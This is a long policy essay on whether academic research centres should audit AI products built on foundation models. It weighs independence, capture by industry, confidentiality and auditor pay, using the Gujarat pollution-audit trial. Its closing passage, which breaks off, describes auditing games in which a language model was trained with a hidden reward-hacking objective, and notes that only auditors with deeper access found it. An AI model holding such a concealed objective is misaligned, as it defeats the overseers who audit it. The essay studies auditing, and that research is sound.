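# Should Academic Research Centres Audit AI Systems Built on Foundation Models?

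## What an independent AI audit is and who can carry one out

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion that other people may rely on. The idea comes from older practices such as financial auditing and product certification, but the research field is young. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*.

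Many AI products now run on a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data and that others adapt or build into their own products. A downstream system is the finished product together with its prompts, data, tools, safeguards and users. Nobody has settled who should audit these systems. Accountancy firms, nonprofits and government institutes already do some of the work, and universities are another candidate. Whether universities are a good choice depends on what an audit requires and which part of it they would do.

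### From the model developer to the ward

A hospital might buy its doctors an AI assistant that summarises patient charts, answers questions and drafts notes, from a vendor that built it on another company's foundation model. Hospitals commonly use outside suppliers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of those had tools from a developer other than the hospital itself or its records vendor.

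The model developer trained the model. The system builder, here the vendor, wrote the standing instructions that precede every question, connected the model to patient records and added filters. The deployer, here the hospital, decided which staff may use the assistant and for what. One organisation can fill two of these roles. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that itself put an assistant based on Qwen3-235B into its record system. In five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant.

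Each party knows something the others do not. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The vendor knows its own instructions and filters. The hospital knows its patients and can find out how often doctors overrule the tool. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically no one sees the whole chain. The European Union's AI Act helps only a little. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), model developers must give vendors only high-level documentation under the Act, and the two sides must cover the rest by written agreement.

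A supplier's reputation is a poor substitute for an independent audit. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025) reports that an audit specialist from Grant Thornton, speaking at an accountants' conference, warned against relying on a security certificate and a famous vendor, because what counts is how the customer has set up the model in its own environment.

Testing the model alone would take the least work, since one result could serve every product built on it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such a test would miss. In the study, 34 models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six set-ups, and a radiologist labelled wrong answers as high-risk if they could plausibly lead to harm. Given only the question, the models averaged 73.5% correct and chose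 a high-risk wrong answer 12.0% of the time. When they also had a short clinician's note supporting the right answer, they averaged 94.1% correct and chose a high-risk wrong answer 2.6% of the time.

Two other set-ups are closer to what a vendor would sell, because they fetch material from a radiology reference site. A single search gave 76.0% accuracy and 9.6% high-risk errors. A hospital that chose by accuracy would pick the multi-step search, which scored 78.1%, even though it produced slightly more high-risk errors (10.3%) and more risky wrong answers that the model gave consistently when asked again (8.0% against 5.7%).

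Across all the models and set-ups, the set-up accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk error and the model family for 8%. These figures probably overstate how much the set-up would matter in a hospital. Two of the six set-ups used notes written by someone who already knew the answer, which no hospital can supply, and the high-risk rate differed by less than three percentage points between the bare question and the two search set-ups. Even so, the hospital could not have used a score for the bare model to decide which search method to buy.

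Other failures arise where parts of the system connect. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems beyond the model, and its hospital examples fit the assistant well. Patient records may pick up formatting errors on the way to the model. Doctors may use its recommendations in triage in ways nobody planned. A summary from a commercial language model may feed a second system that predicts clinical risk. Few existing checks cover these connections. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

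The product also changes after the sale. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how model providers release unannounced updates that improve average performance but worsen performance on some tasks, and how they rarely disclose these declines.

Model tests are still necessary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the claim, but their reasoning is sound because a vendor cannot vouch for training data it has never seen. Applied strictly, however, the rule would disqualify most downstream audits for now, since they report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Mökander and colleagues propose a more workable system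 of separate audits for the developer's governance, the model and the application, with the results of each informing the others.

### Audits, evaluations and research studies

People in the field use these words loosely. Of the 16 experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), two regarded evaluation as part of auditing and two regarded the reverse as true. More agreed that audits are broader and cover how a company develops, deploys and governs its systems. Legal definitions, such as California's of an AI auditor, may differ. When deciding who should do the work, it helps to distinguish the three activities by their criteria, their conclusion and the people who rely on them.

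| | Criteria | Conclusion | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research study | Chosen by the researchers to answer a question | A general finding, open to dispute | Other researchers, and anyone who judges that it carries over |
| Evaluation | A measure of what a model or system does | A score or description, with no verdict required | The developer, a buyer, or an auditor who needs evidence |
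| Audit | Stated standards, rules or company claims | A judgement on whether a particular system or organisation meets them | Buyers, regulators, insurers and others who cannot check for themselves |

The radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues is a research study. It is relevant to the hospital's purchase, but it did not examine the assistant itself. If the vendor ran the same 200 questions through its own product, that would be an evaluation. An audit would also require someone to state what rate of high-risk error is tolerable, look at how the wards use the tool, and sign a conclusion. The tolerable rate depends on what the tool does. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) calls for different evidence for a system that drafts text than for one that initiates actions or writes to patients directly.

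Aerospace audits are stricter. Davis and colleagues list three conditions for them: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence at the same level as the fault, so that a claim about a system requires a test of that system. Published AI audits often fail to meet the third condition. One paper in their review claimed to audit melanoma-detection systems but measured only the model's performance.

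Where no standard exists yet, an auditor can run what Mökander and colleagues call a risk audit instead of a compliance audit. A compliance audit checks a system against fixed rules, while a risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. A risk audit is more like research, and a buyer will find it harder to treat its conclusion as a pass or fail.

### Who hires the auditor, and what the auditor can see

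Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort auditors by their relationship to the auditee, the company or body being audited. Internal auditors are the auditee's employees. Contracted auditors are outsiders whom the auditee selects or pays, and the arrangement is called "auditee-pays" when it does both. Fully external auditors are outsiders whom the auditee neither selects nor pays. They may be public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, civil society groups or academics.

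The hospital's own staff would know the wards better than any outside auditor. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls internal audit units necessary but not sufficient for government agencies that use AI, because the units may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team under review. The same concern largely applies to a hospital. Outside auditors see less. A contract can fix this by giving them access to non-public information, but Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant such access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

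Auditors can have different degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box access gives a partial view of them. Mökander and colleagues use a scale that extends to everything the developer has, including training data, internal processes and the reasons for design choices. Experiments can test how much more an auditor finds with deeper access.

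Full access to a model does not give an auditor full access to a product built on it. Neumann and Singh make this point about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download while the software around them stays closed. An auditor of the hospital assistant could have every parameter of the model and still know nothing about the vendor's filters. Privacy rules also restrict access. In the hospital project behind *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the records vendor managed all traffic with the language model under contract, and third parties could not read the messages, so an auditor would have had to get real exchanges from the hospital.

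### Three conditions of independence

Taking no money from the vendor does not make an auditor independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set three conditions and treat all of them as necessary:

- free judgement and publication, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access;
- the practical ability to run tests and to repeat them;
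- enough institutional continuity to keep testing over time.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute shows that an organisation can have some of these without others. Its permanent team and multi-year mandate give it much of the continuity it needs. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the exercise's lead ran the tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the network's exercises, or of computing power reserved for its evaluations.

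Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, is nearly the opposite case. Its creators designed the test, ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models and published the results. But OpenAI supplied free credits for the work, with no documented right to more, so they had no guarantee of a second round when the next models came out. Several co-authors also had ties to a model provider, which leaves some doubt about the first condition as well.

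Adan and colleagues coded twelve African projects in this way. Evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the resources were never more than partially independent. Twelve cases are too few for statistics, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link between controlling resources and being independent follows partly from their definition of independence. Even the projects they rated highest relied on money or volunteer time that could end with the project.

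A university laboratory that tested the hospital assistant could fail in the same ways. The vendor might close the laboratory's account. A safe harbour, which is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans, addresses that danger. The grant might also end just before the vendor switches models. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the findings of an auditor who can test only once may soon be out of date.

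### The candidates, and five jobs for a university

Four kinds of body could audit downstream systems.

- Commercial firms, among them the accountancy groups PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY, sell audits to companies that want to manage technology risks.
- Nonprofit evaluators, such as ForHumanity and the Algorithmic Justice League, examine systems to inform the public.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.
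- Academic centres are research units inside universities or public research institutes, as distinct from companies that spin out of them.

Stein and colleagues place academics among the most independent auditors but suspect that they are less efficient and flexible than private firms. They split an audit into three steps that different bodies can carry out: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. This division matters for universities because a centre could take on any of five jobs, and an argument for taking on one may not justify taking on another.

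A research centre could test a product without the company's consent and publish what it finds. This approach gives the centre the most freedom of judgement but usually the least access. It works far better for a companion chatbot that anyone can open than for a hospital assistant that only staff can log into.

A research centre could work as a contracted auditor, with access to instructions, logs and staff that a critic never gets. Its independence then depends largely on who the client is. If a hospital commissions an audit of a vendor's software, the vendor neither picks nor pays the auditor. But if the audit also covers the hospital's own use of the software, the hospital is paying to have itself assessed.

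A public authority could officially appoint the centre as an auditor, perhaps as an independent verification organisation, which is a body it designates or licenses to assess AI systems. The law could then give the centre access that no vendor would give voluntarily. The centre would probably need accreditation, which is formal confirmation by a recognised body that an auditor is competent and impartial. It would also have to deliver verdicts on a schedule that does not follow the academic year.

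A centre that validates audit methods would check whether auditors' tests measure what they are supposed to, without issuing a verdict on any product. For example, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) examines how much of an apparent safety gain in a clinical model comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the automated judge that scores it. Any firm that audits with such judges needs to know this. Some validation needs no access at all. Adan and colleagues, for instance, describe a critique of the medical benchmark HealthBench that drew only on public documents.

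Finally, a centre could check other auditors, for example through back-checks, which repeat part of an audit to find out whether the first auditor reported truthfully. Brundage and colleagues want a standing "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Stein and colleagues found a working version in American telecommunications, where private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices and public bodies judge only the auditors. A centre doing this would need the first auditor's evidence as well as access to the product, and it could hardly check a firm that also funds its laboratory.

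## The arguments for and against universities as auditors

Arguments for and against universities as auditors of AI products should compare them with the alternatives, which are commercial firms, nonprofits, government institutes or no audit at all. An objection counts against universities only if another kind of auditor does better on it. A quality that all outside auditors share is no reason to choose a university.

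### The case for universities

The most common argument for universities as auditors is that the public has more reason to trust their assessments, because a company cannot credibly assess its own product and a university has no competing product to protect. Ruff (2026) argues roughly this in *From Campus to Community Part 3*, and adds that academics built widely used AI benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench. Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which hosts the kind of partnership between universities and industry that the essay recommends.

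The first premise is sound, but it supports any outsider, since an accountancy firm has no rival language model either. The second is only partly true. Universities patent discoveries, license them and spin off companies, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes growing pressure on them to do more of it. A research centre that sells no advice does have a narrower advantage, because it has no consulting income to protect, whereas audit firms often hope to sell other services to the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, an arrangement that many people blame in part for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. But a rule could give every auditor the same advantage. *Key Institutional Considerations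 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes barring auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

A second argument for universities is that academics routinely publish their methods, which makes their audits easier to check. People who rely on an audit cannot check the product themselves, so they are safer if other experts can check the audit. Chesterman and Loy, who both work at the National University of Singapore, argue that the authority of universities rests on such practices, including peer review and transparent methods. But contracts can limit this openness. Raji and colleagues report that the contract for an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics restricted what the auditors could share. Some secrecy is also legitimate. Brundage and colleagues want test sets kept private because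 a company could train its model on published questions. Academic openness matters most where no law requires auditors to publish. If a public registry held a summary of every audit, as Raji and colleagues propose, commercial firms would have to be nearly as open.

The argument from subject expertise is stronger, and it applies to downstream systems more than to bare models. Judging whether a hospital assistant's summary is dangerous requires knowing what a doctor would do after reading it, and universities employ doctors, lawyers and education researchers as well as computer scientists. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to write its criteria. Kalkar and colleagues would have auditors approved only for defined kinds of work, so that a body qualified to assess AI tutors for classrooms could not automatically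 assess a company's cyber tools.

However, other organisations can hire the people who have this expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to subcontract to specialists, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* refers to independent professionals, not universities. Some of the necessary knowledge is not academic. Kalkar and colleagues, for example, cite a framework for testing accessibility that puts disabled people on the test team and tries products in homes and workplaces. The argument therefore shows that an audit of the hospital assistant needs a clinician, but not that a university should sign the report. That conclusion would also require that firms cannot hire enough clinicians, or that clinicians judge less freely when an audit firm pays them.

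Faculties outside computer science may also be more independent of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture", in which the small pool of evaluators shares social circles and ideas about risk with the staff of the leading AI companies. An education faculty is probably further from those circles than a machine-learning laboratory whose graduates join the same companies.

Another argument for university audits is that universities' public mission includes asking unprofitable questions. Some harms take years to emerge, and no client wants to pay to find them, so companies have little reason to look. Ruff puts the necessary research horizon at five to ten years, which companies cannot sustain on quarterly earnings cycles. Chesterman and Loy want universities to act as counterweights to private interests, and cite evidence that corporate safety research focuses more on the stages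 before release than on later problems such as bias.

Nonprofits and government institutes also have public missions, and any institution with such a mission still needs funding for salaries. Ruff says that US federal research funding is under pressure not seen in decades, and recommends more collaboration with industry through foundations. Such collaboration would weaken the argument that universities are neutral. Government funding also carries risks. Chesterman and Loy observe that research funding in the United States has been used to enforce ideological compliance. The argument from public mission still has some force when an audit has no client, because the alternative to a university audit may be no audit.

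The last argument in favour is that qualified auditors are scarce and universities have many people with the technical skills, so auditing should draw on them. Brundage and colleagues accept this, calling the academic talent pool "impossible to ignore" and suggesting extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, who would gain income and experience. But a student can learn at a university and then audit for a firm. The argument supports universities as auditors only if people learn the work best by doing it under supervision, as junior doctors do in teaching hospitals. That is plausible in a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and largely ad hoc, but it would justify only a modest number of university audits, not a leading role for universities.

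### Capture by industry

Some objections to universities as auditors apply equally to other auditors. For example, the UK AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too young to certify that a system is safe. That is a good reason to distrust certificates from any auditor, since commercial firms and government institutes work with the same science.

The charge of capture needs a longer answer. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, offers its best-known version. Applied to auditing, it has four steps:

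1. The celebrated AI advances of the preceding decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from breakthroughs in technique.
2. A few large technology companies hold those resources.
3. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on these companies, which gain influence over universities and over what the public learns about AI.
4. People who depend on a company have reason to avoid findings that could cost them access, even when nobody censors them.

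If all four steps hold, a university is a poor judge of the industry's products. The fourth step follows the wording of Adan and colleagues, who build on the essay. Whittaker supports the argument with a parallel from the Cold War, when US military dominance of research shaped what academics studied and led to the punishment of dissenters. Wallach (2022), an emeritus chair in technology and ethics at Yale's bioethics centre, went further in a *Fortune* commentary and judged the tech industry's capture of universities nearly complete. The Cold War parallel shows that funders can distort a field of research, but not how far AI companies have distorted this one or whether typical academic product tests are more lenient as a result.

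The third step is also weaker for downstream audits than for research on the largest models. An auditor can test a companion chatbot with an account and some time, without the data centre needed to build a frontier model. Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack access develop their tests on open models and transfer them to closed ones.

In downstream auditing, however, one large donor could compromise a centre's judgement on a whole class of products, because hundreds of products may run on the same few models. A centre funded by a model developer may feel free to criticise a small hospital vendor, but less free to say that the fault lies in the developer's model.

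A commercial auditor paid by the vendor depends on it more directly than a professor with a general grant does. Many nonprofit assessors are no safer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Whittaker also says that critics outside academia are in a treacherous position. But not all nonprofits are so dependent. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the nonprofit Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its survival.

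Government institutes can avoid company money, but official status does not guarantee access. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor general credible and complete data on time.

Capture is therefore a serious objection to some university centres but a weak one to universities as a class. The form of support matters a good deal. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for its duration, because the model's provider cannot withdraw it, but they treat free model credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. A centre could accept the grant and refuse the credits. In a passage that Antonio Casilli circulated on a mailing list, Whittaker asks scholars to name their compromises openly. Disclosure helps readers discount a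 finding, but it does not make up for research that a laboratory quietly decided not to do.

### Careers, secrecy and lawsuits

Another objection is that academics will tend to audit a product once and move on. Products change, so an audit is useful only if someone repeats it, but a repeat that finds nothing new is hard to publish, and academic careers depend on publishing new results. Raji and colleagues warn that giving access only to academics may direct attention to questions that are good for "academic novelty" but of little use to the people affected. Chesterman and Loy describe pressure to publish or perish, which university rankings reinforce.

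Firms and government testers are probably better suited to repeating checks. A firm earns as much from the tenth check as from the first, and a government can make repetition part of its testers' jobs. Chesterman and Loy want universities to reward replication in hiring and promotion, and a centre could also employ permanent technical staff who don't need to publish. Both remedies depend on universities changing how they treat staff. The objection also seems at odds with Ruff's claim that universities are suited to following a deployed system for years, though perhaps the institutions can wait that long for results even if their staff on short contracts can't.

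Slow publication is a lesser problem. The product may have changed by the time a journal article about it appears, but researchers can post results before peer review or send them to the vendor the same day. Developers put all outside testers under time pressure, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" deadlines. A firm with full-time auditors will still usually respond faster than a professor who is also teaching.

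Confidentiality is harder to arrange. A vendor or hospital that hands over instructions, logs and patient records will require the centre to keep them confidential. Academics need to publish, so it seems that a centre must give up either access to this material or the freedom to write openly about it.

Medical researchers already study confidential records and publish results that identify no patient. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company and the overseeing body receive a full report and the public receives a shorter statement of scope, result and limits. A university can work this way if it accepts that some audits will never become good papers. Confidentiality is therefore a strong objection only to centres that insist on publishing all their evidence. Commercial auditors may keep secrets more reliably, but they have less reason to inform the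 public.

A company may take legal action against people who test its product without permission. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers who studied Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, that Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and that the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. An auditor with a contract has permission and is safer, so this risk falls mainly on academics and nonprofits who act as outside critics.

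A company might also sue over an audit's conclusions if an unfavourable report hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less capital than developers and may reasonably refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. A large accountancy firm can raise its fees to cover that risk, but a grant-funded university department cannot. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop co-convened by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wanted safe harbours, which could protect every kind of good-faith tester. Brundage and colleagues sensibly caution that such protection should not free both developer and auditor from liability for the same harm.

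### Universities as customers, famous names and critics

Universities use the products they might audit. Sackley (2026), in *Pluralistic idealism alone won't govern the future*, lists admissions triage, assessment and student support among universities' current uses of AI. Teleki, Choi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 79 US universities and found that they had issued rules on AI use but lagged in giving people ways to understand and contest decisions that involve AI. A university that has bought an AI grading tool has reason to hope the tool passes its audit, and more reason if it owns part of the vendor.

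Accountancy firms and governments also buy AI, so being a customer does not set universities apart. A centre should not audit products that its own university sells or relies on, and recusal of this kind handles most conflicts of interest. It would be harder in medicine, because the clinicians who know AI assistants best often work in university hospitals that use them. The centre would have to find a second hospital, which is feasible but less convenient than having every expert on one campus.

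Two further objections apply more to universities because they grow with the auditor's reputation. The first is that the more readers trust an auditor, the more they will over-read a narrow audit. Companies can influence what an auditor examines, and readers tend to remember who did the audit and forget its scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, whose audits seem too narrow to have changed employers' practices much.

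Raji and colleagues describe how the consulting company ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells job interview software, by reviewing the documentation of a single assessment without independently testing the data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also describe how Clearview AI used the name of a civil liberties organisation to advertise perfect accuracy across demographic groups "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology". Clearview was facing legal action at the time over how it had collected its pictures.

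Neither case involved a university, so the problem is not unique to universities, though they may have more credibility to lend. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to a particular version, setting and use, and list what the auditor left out. CDT (2025) likewise asks auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. These measures help careful readers but would not have stopped Clearview's advertisement, so a university should also keep the right to contradict its client in public.

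The other objection is that contracts turn a company's critics into its suppliers. Only a few people have the skill and the inclination to criticise a given product. A company that hires one of them can impose secrecy, and the critic may hold back in the hope of another contract. Casilli's excerpts from the capture essay include the charge that technology companies fund and promote their "weakest critics". The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, says that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, which leaves room for such choices. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already followed.

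A university that signs an audit contract may no longer be free to publish criticism of the product. An advocacy group carries the same risk, but the public loses nothing when an accountancy firm signs, because the firm was never going to publish an unwelcome study. In return, the university gains access to the product, and academics elsewhere are not bound by its contract. Losing one critic hardly matters for a widely used chatbot, but it could matter a lot for a specialised clinical product that only three research groups in the world understand. The objection is also much weaker if a public authority appoints and pays the university.

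### What the main proposals would have universities do

The main proposals differ over who should audit, but they also differ over what needs auditing.

| | Main auditors | Place of universities | Systems in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Vetted outsiders with legal protection and access | One kind of auditor beside law firms, journalists and public interest groups | Algorithmic products in general |
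| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit | A source of trained people and specialist partners | Leading AI developers |
| Stein and colleagues | Public bodies for the most critical tests, private auditors under public oversight for much of the rest | Independent, but possibly less efficient | Advanced AI models |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Officially designated verification organisations | Validators of audit methods, among other bodies | Models and products in use |
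| Chesterman and Loy | No audit scheme | Judges of knowledge and counterweights to companies | AI and research in general |

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other industries, from children's toys to nursing homes, and found that all of them gave auditors some confidential access. Wherever the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. They conclude that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and sets its scope. They propose letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Academics would qualify for protection as auditors, but so would others, such as residents who criticise a policing tool used in their neighbourhood.

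Brundage and colleagues begin from the need for deep access and speed. Their list of possible providers includes specialist nonprofits, law firms, accountancy firms and government entities, but not universities. They give no argument against universities, and several of them work at one. They seem to think of academics as individuals with useful skills, and the careers objection is a reason to agree. They share much of the worry about auditees paying for their own audits, and have called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

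Stein and colleagues want a public body more involved in audits when the risk is more dangerous and uncertain, the information is more sensitive and verification costs more. Their nine case studies describe who audits in other industries but do not measure whether the audits work, so they offer at most weak support for this approach. The criteria also give mixed results for the hospital assistant, which could seriously harm patients but comes from a crowded market and holds few state secrets. Under this approach, private or publicly appointed auditors could probably gather the evidence while a public body judged the gravest risks. A university could be one of the appointed auditors.

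Most of the objections to universities as auditors do not apply if academics act only as critics or method-builders. Critics sign no contract, and groups that validate tests need less confidential information than auditors and can publish more. But Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. For example, a university that designs the standard test for clinical assistants has partly decided which assistants pass.

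These proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to. The same person could want a public body to test the underlying model, a private firm to inspect the vendor's security, and a medical school to check whether the tool misleads doctors. The main disagreement is over whether the company under audit may choose its auditor and set the terms, and whether a university's name makes that acceptable.

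### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to claims that evidence could support or refute:

- **Auditors report more truthfully when the auditee neither picks nor pays them.** If so, a university on a vendor's payroll may be worse than a firm that a regulator assigns.
- **Deeper access reveals serious faults that outside testing misses.** If the gain is small for downstream products, academics can do most of the useful work as critics.
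- **Academic tests find faults that matter, soon enough for someone to fix them.** A record of correct but outdated findings would support the objection about careers and speed.
- **Universities that audit by contract or appointment keep control of scope and publication.** The telling cases are those with bad news for the client.
- **Academic researchers depend on AI companies for money, models or computing power at least as much as rival auditors do, and this softens their findings.** The second half needs separate evidence, because dependence alone does not show a softer finding.
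- **University centres can keep enough skilled people to repeat an audit after every major update.** Staffing and funding records bear on this more than mission statements do.
- **Legal rights of access for academics lead to completed audits.** A right that nobody manages to use would favour bodies with the staff and lawyers to press for it.

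## Experiments on auditors' pay, access and resources

Researchers have run experiments on two of the disputed claims, one about auditors' pay and the other about deeper access. The strongest evidence on pay comes from audits of factory pollution in India. The evidence on access comes from AI models whose faults the researchers knew in advance, so that they could score the auditors. No experiment had a university centre audit an AI product already on sale, so the results apply only partly to that case.

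### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

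In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found signs that the rules were not working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

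With the state regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial on all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
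- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges take readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of the plants as above the legal limit, while the colleges' readings put 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

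The reformed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Roughly six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of this reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty comparison plants also account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

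Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them. The same firms behaved differently under different terms, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. This is a reason to look at a university's contract before considering its reputation.

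### What the trial implies for universities

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from central payment. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can shop for a lenient one even when the fee comes from a central pool. An assigned auditor whose fee is too low will still skip measurements. If nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can pocket a higher fee or hand it back to the plant.

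There is weaker evidence for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too. Duflo and colleagues have no comparable evidence for central payment.

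A university that refuses a vendor's money has therefore adopted only one part of the Gujarat reform. The trial did not examine an arrangement in which a central fund pays the university, as Raji and colleagues propose, but nobody repeats the university's tests.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether academics are more honest than firms. Gujarat's most polluting plants must use an engineering college or a similar institution as their auditor, but the researchers studied only the private firms. The colleges took part only as checkers, so they had no clients to please among the plants in the sample. This is encouraging for universities that want to do back-checks, but the researchers treated the colleges' readings as the truth, and they warn that over a longer period checkers might start to collude with auditors.

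Two studies of credit ratings, neither of them an experiment, suggest that payment can also sway large, established organisations. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance staff judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them.

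A university centre whose researchers depend on the next contract could face similar pressure. It should therefore keep the people who negotiate contracts away from the people who write the findings.

Pollution is easier to back-check than most of what an AI auditor would examine, because two teams can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Two teams could also compare a hospital AI assistant's error rate on a fixed set of questions, if the vendor keeps the tested version available. Judgements about whether a hospital supervises its staff well would be much harder to compare. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A vendor has less reason to act on an accurate university report if no one will enforce it.

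### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers can test how much access an auditor needs by running an auditing game, in which they train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies failed.

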